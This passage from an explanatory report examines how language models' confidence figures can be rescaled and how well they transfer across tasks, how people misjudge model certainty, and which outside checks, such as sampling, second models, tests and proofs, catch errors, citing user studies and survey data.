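The company could also correct the model's confidence figures. If the correction doesn't reorder the figures or make different ones equal, AUROC stays the same, because it depends only on their order.

Rescaling doesn't make a confidence threshold better at filtering out errors either. The answers with a confidence of at least *t* are exactly those with a rescaled confidence of at least *g*(*t*), so any set of answers that a threshold lets through after rescaling, errors included, could also be selected by a threshold before rescaling. Shen uses this argument to prove that rescaling can't improve the trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer errors.

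Rescaling can calibrate a model's confidence by replacing each figure *p* with *g*(*p*), the share of answers at that confidence that are right, provided this share rises with *p*. In the example, the 600 most confident answers would get 97.5% and the next 300 would get 84%. The 90% rule would then accept only those 600, as a 99% threshold did before rescaling.

Some methods lose information. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the data, can give several confidence levels the same value. In Shen's tests, it reduced the number of distinct levels from 20.2 to 5.3 on average.

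A correction can fail on a new task because it is based on how often the model was right at each level of confidence on the old one. Qwen2.5 7B needed a temperature of 0.97 on school science questions, which is almost no correction, and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. The thresholds Shen chose on the science questions also let through too many errors on TruthfulQA. Rescaling confidence separately for each question set reduced Gemma 3 12B's excess over the 20% error limit from 12.6 points to 0.9. Llama 3.1 8B remained about 30 points over the limit because its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

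An update to the model can cause the same problem, since confidence may lag behind changes in which questions the model can answer correctly. Wang and colleagues also found that confidence measures that performed equally well on one checkpoint could behave very differently on others. A correction that works on the current version may therefore fail on the next.

### What people think models know

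Most users never see a token probability, so they judge an answer by its wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much information they lose by doing so. Each of 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. In the first experiment, which included 122 of the participants, the models wrote their explanations in their usual style.

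| Model and questions | AUROC, model's probabilities | AUROC, people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' probabilities contained a good deal of information about which answers were right, but little of it reached the readers. People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions. This may be partly because the researchers chose questions across the models' levels of confidence, which probably included more doubtful answers than users ordinarily see.

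In the second experiment, the explanations varied in length and began with a phrase such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". Both the length and the phrase affected people's confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors, with an AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a statement of confidence alone.

Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases in which the phrase matched the model's own probability. People's estimates became better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly, but their own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate. A warning is of limited use to people who have no other way to find the answer. Across the exam experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose another, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

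People also seem to respond more to a system's certainty than to its correctness. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their own decisions from 1 to 7. Their ratings averaged about 5.9 when the AI system's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low, but were only about 0.1 higher when its advice was right than when it was wrong. The kind of explanation made no difference.

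### When a model expresses doubt

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" made people more likely to check an answer themselves. Whether they then make better decisions depends on where the doubt appears.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes the clearest test of this, a puzzle task in which a person tells an AI model which piece to place without seeing the pieces. In the study, 210 people read recorded exchanges and decided whether to accept the model's move. The model, GPT-4.1, had chosen the right piece only 36% of the time.

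| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| With the description and well-placed doubt | 74% | 36% |
| With the description and doubt based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |

For the third row, the researchers added wording that expressed doubt to about half of the wrong moves. No deployed system could do this, because the wrong moves wouldn't be identified in advance. For the last row, they added the same wording wherever the model's stated beliefs about the pieces were most uncertain. Those beliefs had an AUROC of 0.5 on these moves, so the doubt was placed almost at random. Compared with the description alone, this wording lowered acceptance of right moves by about 18 points and of wrong moves by only seven.

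Participants were judging recordings, and their choices had no real consequences. Even so, the experiment shows that making a model sound less confident can do harm if it doesn't express more doubt when it is wrong than when it is right. The plain description helped without any estimate of confidence because it gave people something to compare with their instructions.

### Do people check less as models improve?

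Surveys don't show clearly how often people check AI output. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). About 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they did so at least some of the time. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites two other surveys. In one, fewer than a third of users verified AI content, and in the other, 66% of employees relied on it without checking. These figures may conflict less than they seem to, because a person who checks only occasionally could fit either description.

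Usage records suggest that polish and familiarity both affect how people check a model's work. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with its Claude models. When the model produced something that looked finished, such as a document or an app, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question its reasoning, though they may have tested the product elsewhere. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code, a programming tool, let it act without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% with experience. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they hadn't simply stopped supervising it.

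People's attention can also fade within a single session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a company study in which 1,053 paid testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

None of this evidence follows the same people as a model improves. Lijo came closer to a controlled test, but used an AI reviewer instead of a person. The reviewer checked the figures in short business briefs against company filings. When told that the drafts' error rate was a tenth of its true value, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and wrong figures got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

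Better models may also make the remaining errors harder to find. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often. The company's reviewers might therefore miss a larger share of the errors when searching all 900 of the newer model's confident answers than they would if errors were common. Even if a model's error rate halves, total errors rise by half if people use it for three times as much work.

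Access to an AI answer can raise people's confidence even when the answer is wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked about minor visual details in films, chosen because the model nearly always got them wrong. In the experiment that measured confidence, access to the model raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. "I don't know" responses fell from 17% to 1%.

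Paying ten cents for each right answer and deducting ten for each wrong one raised accuracy with AI access to 17%, but confidence stayed at 73.5. The researchers made sure the AI's advice was wrong, so these experiments can't measure how often AI advice misleads people. They do show that people given a fluent answer may stop noticing that they don't know the answer themselves.

### Checks that don't rely on stated confidence

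A user who doubts a confident answer can test it in several other ways, which differ greatly in how much effort they take and what they can detect.

| Check | Extra cost | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled agreement | About 10 to 50 more answers | AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90 for base models on quiz questions | A mistake the model always makes looks certain |
| A second model's judgment | At least one more model response | Found 60% of planted mistakes in research papers | Both models may make the same mistake |
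| Presenting the answer as the user's | One short message | ECE lower by 0.10 to 0.26 on average | Confidence is still too high |
| Source documents | A person's time | Fewer missed errors than with a model's explanation | A suitable source must exist |
| Software tests | Writing and running them | They show directly whether the code works in those cases | They miss cases nobody thought of |
| Machine-checked proof | Writing the claim and proof in a formal language | A program verifies every step | The formal claim may not be the intended one |

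Checking whether a model's sampled answers agree is simple and needs no access to its internals, but the strong result in the table comes from base models. After reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness, a model's answers may agree even when its best guess is doubtful, so agreement is weaker evidence, though disagreement is still a useful warning.

A second model can find errors that the first repeats. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker on published AI papers. Researchers examined 316 possible mistakes it had flagged in 60 papers and confirmed 263 (83%). The checker also found 60% of 90 mistakes the researchers had planted. That detection rate would be just enough to fix the company's rule if the checker did as well on the company's answers. But a clean report from such a checker still leaves considerable doubt, since it missed 40% of the planted mistakes.

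Asking a model about its answer as though the user had written it takes almost no effort and reduces the model's bias towards its own answers, but the benefit is unpredictable. In tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, it lowered the ECE of stated percentages by 0.347 for Qwen3 30B but by only 0.020 for Llama 3.1 70B. ECE and the Brier score can both improve when an overconfident model merely becomes less confident, so these results don't show that the method is better at picking out errors.

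Outside checks are the strongest because they don't depend on how confident the model is. A proof checker, for example, accepts or rejects each step by fixed rules. People then only have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant, which is usually much easier than checking a long proof.

Readers can check ordinary factual answers against the source. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared aids for people checking AI answers and found that people missed more errors when they saw a model's explanation. An explanation that recommends a verdict can lead people to accept that verdict without checking the answer themselves. On complex answers such as summaries, people were most accurate with the full source document, although the differences were not statistically significant.

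### When a record justifies trust

People have strong reason to trust a confident advanced model when they have checked many of its confident answers to similar questions. If 98% of those answers were right, the next one deserves about 98% trust, whether the model stated 90% or 100% confidence. People can rely on this record without understanding how the confidence arose, just as they can rely on a weather forecaster's record without knowing any meteorology. Refusing to rely on such a model also has drawbacks, particularly if the alternative is a slower person who makes more mistakes.

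The record has to be long enough. If *k* randomly chosen answers all turn out to be right, the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/k} \approx \frac{3}{k}.$$

It takes 59 answers without an error to support an error-rate limit of 5%, 299 to support 1%, and 352 to support Lijo's 0.85%. A company that handles thousands of similar requests can check that many answers, but a person with one unusual medical or legal question has no such record to consult.

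If a model has no track record on similar questions, its confident answers deserve much more caution, even if it is excellent at other things. Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence in its answers on Humanity's Last Exam was probably close to 100%, yet more than half were wrong. People also tend to ask for help with questions they find difficult, and these may be harder for the model than the questions in its published tests. A good record on single answers also doesn't carry over to long tasks. If each of 20 steps has a 99% chance of being right and any mistake spoils the result, the task succeeds only 82% of the time. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that in systems of linked models, one component's overconfident mistake goes directly into the next step.

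A record can also go out of date when the model, the questions or the instructions change. The company in the example could easily have missed this, because its reviewers saw only the answers below 90% confidence. After the switch, they would have found 37 errors instead of 225, and the switch would have looked like a complete success. If they had also checked a random sample of 100 confident answers, they would have found about seven errors.
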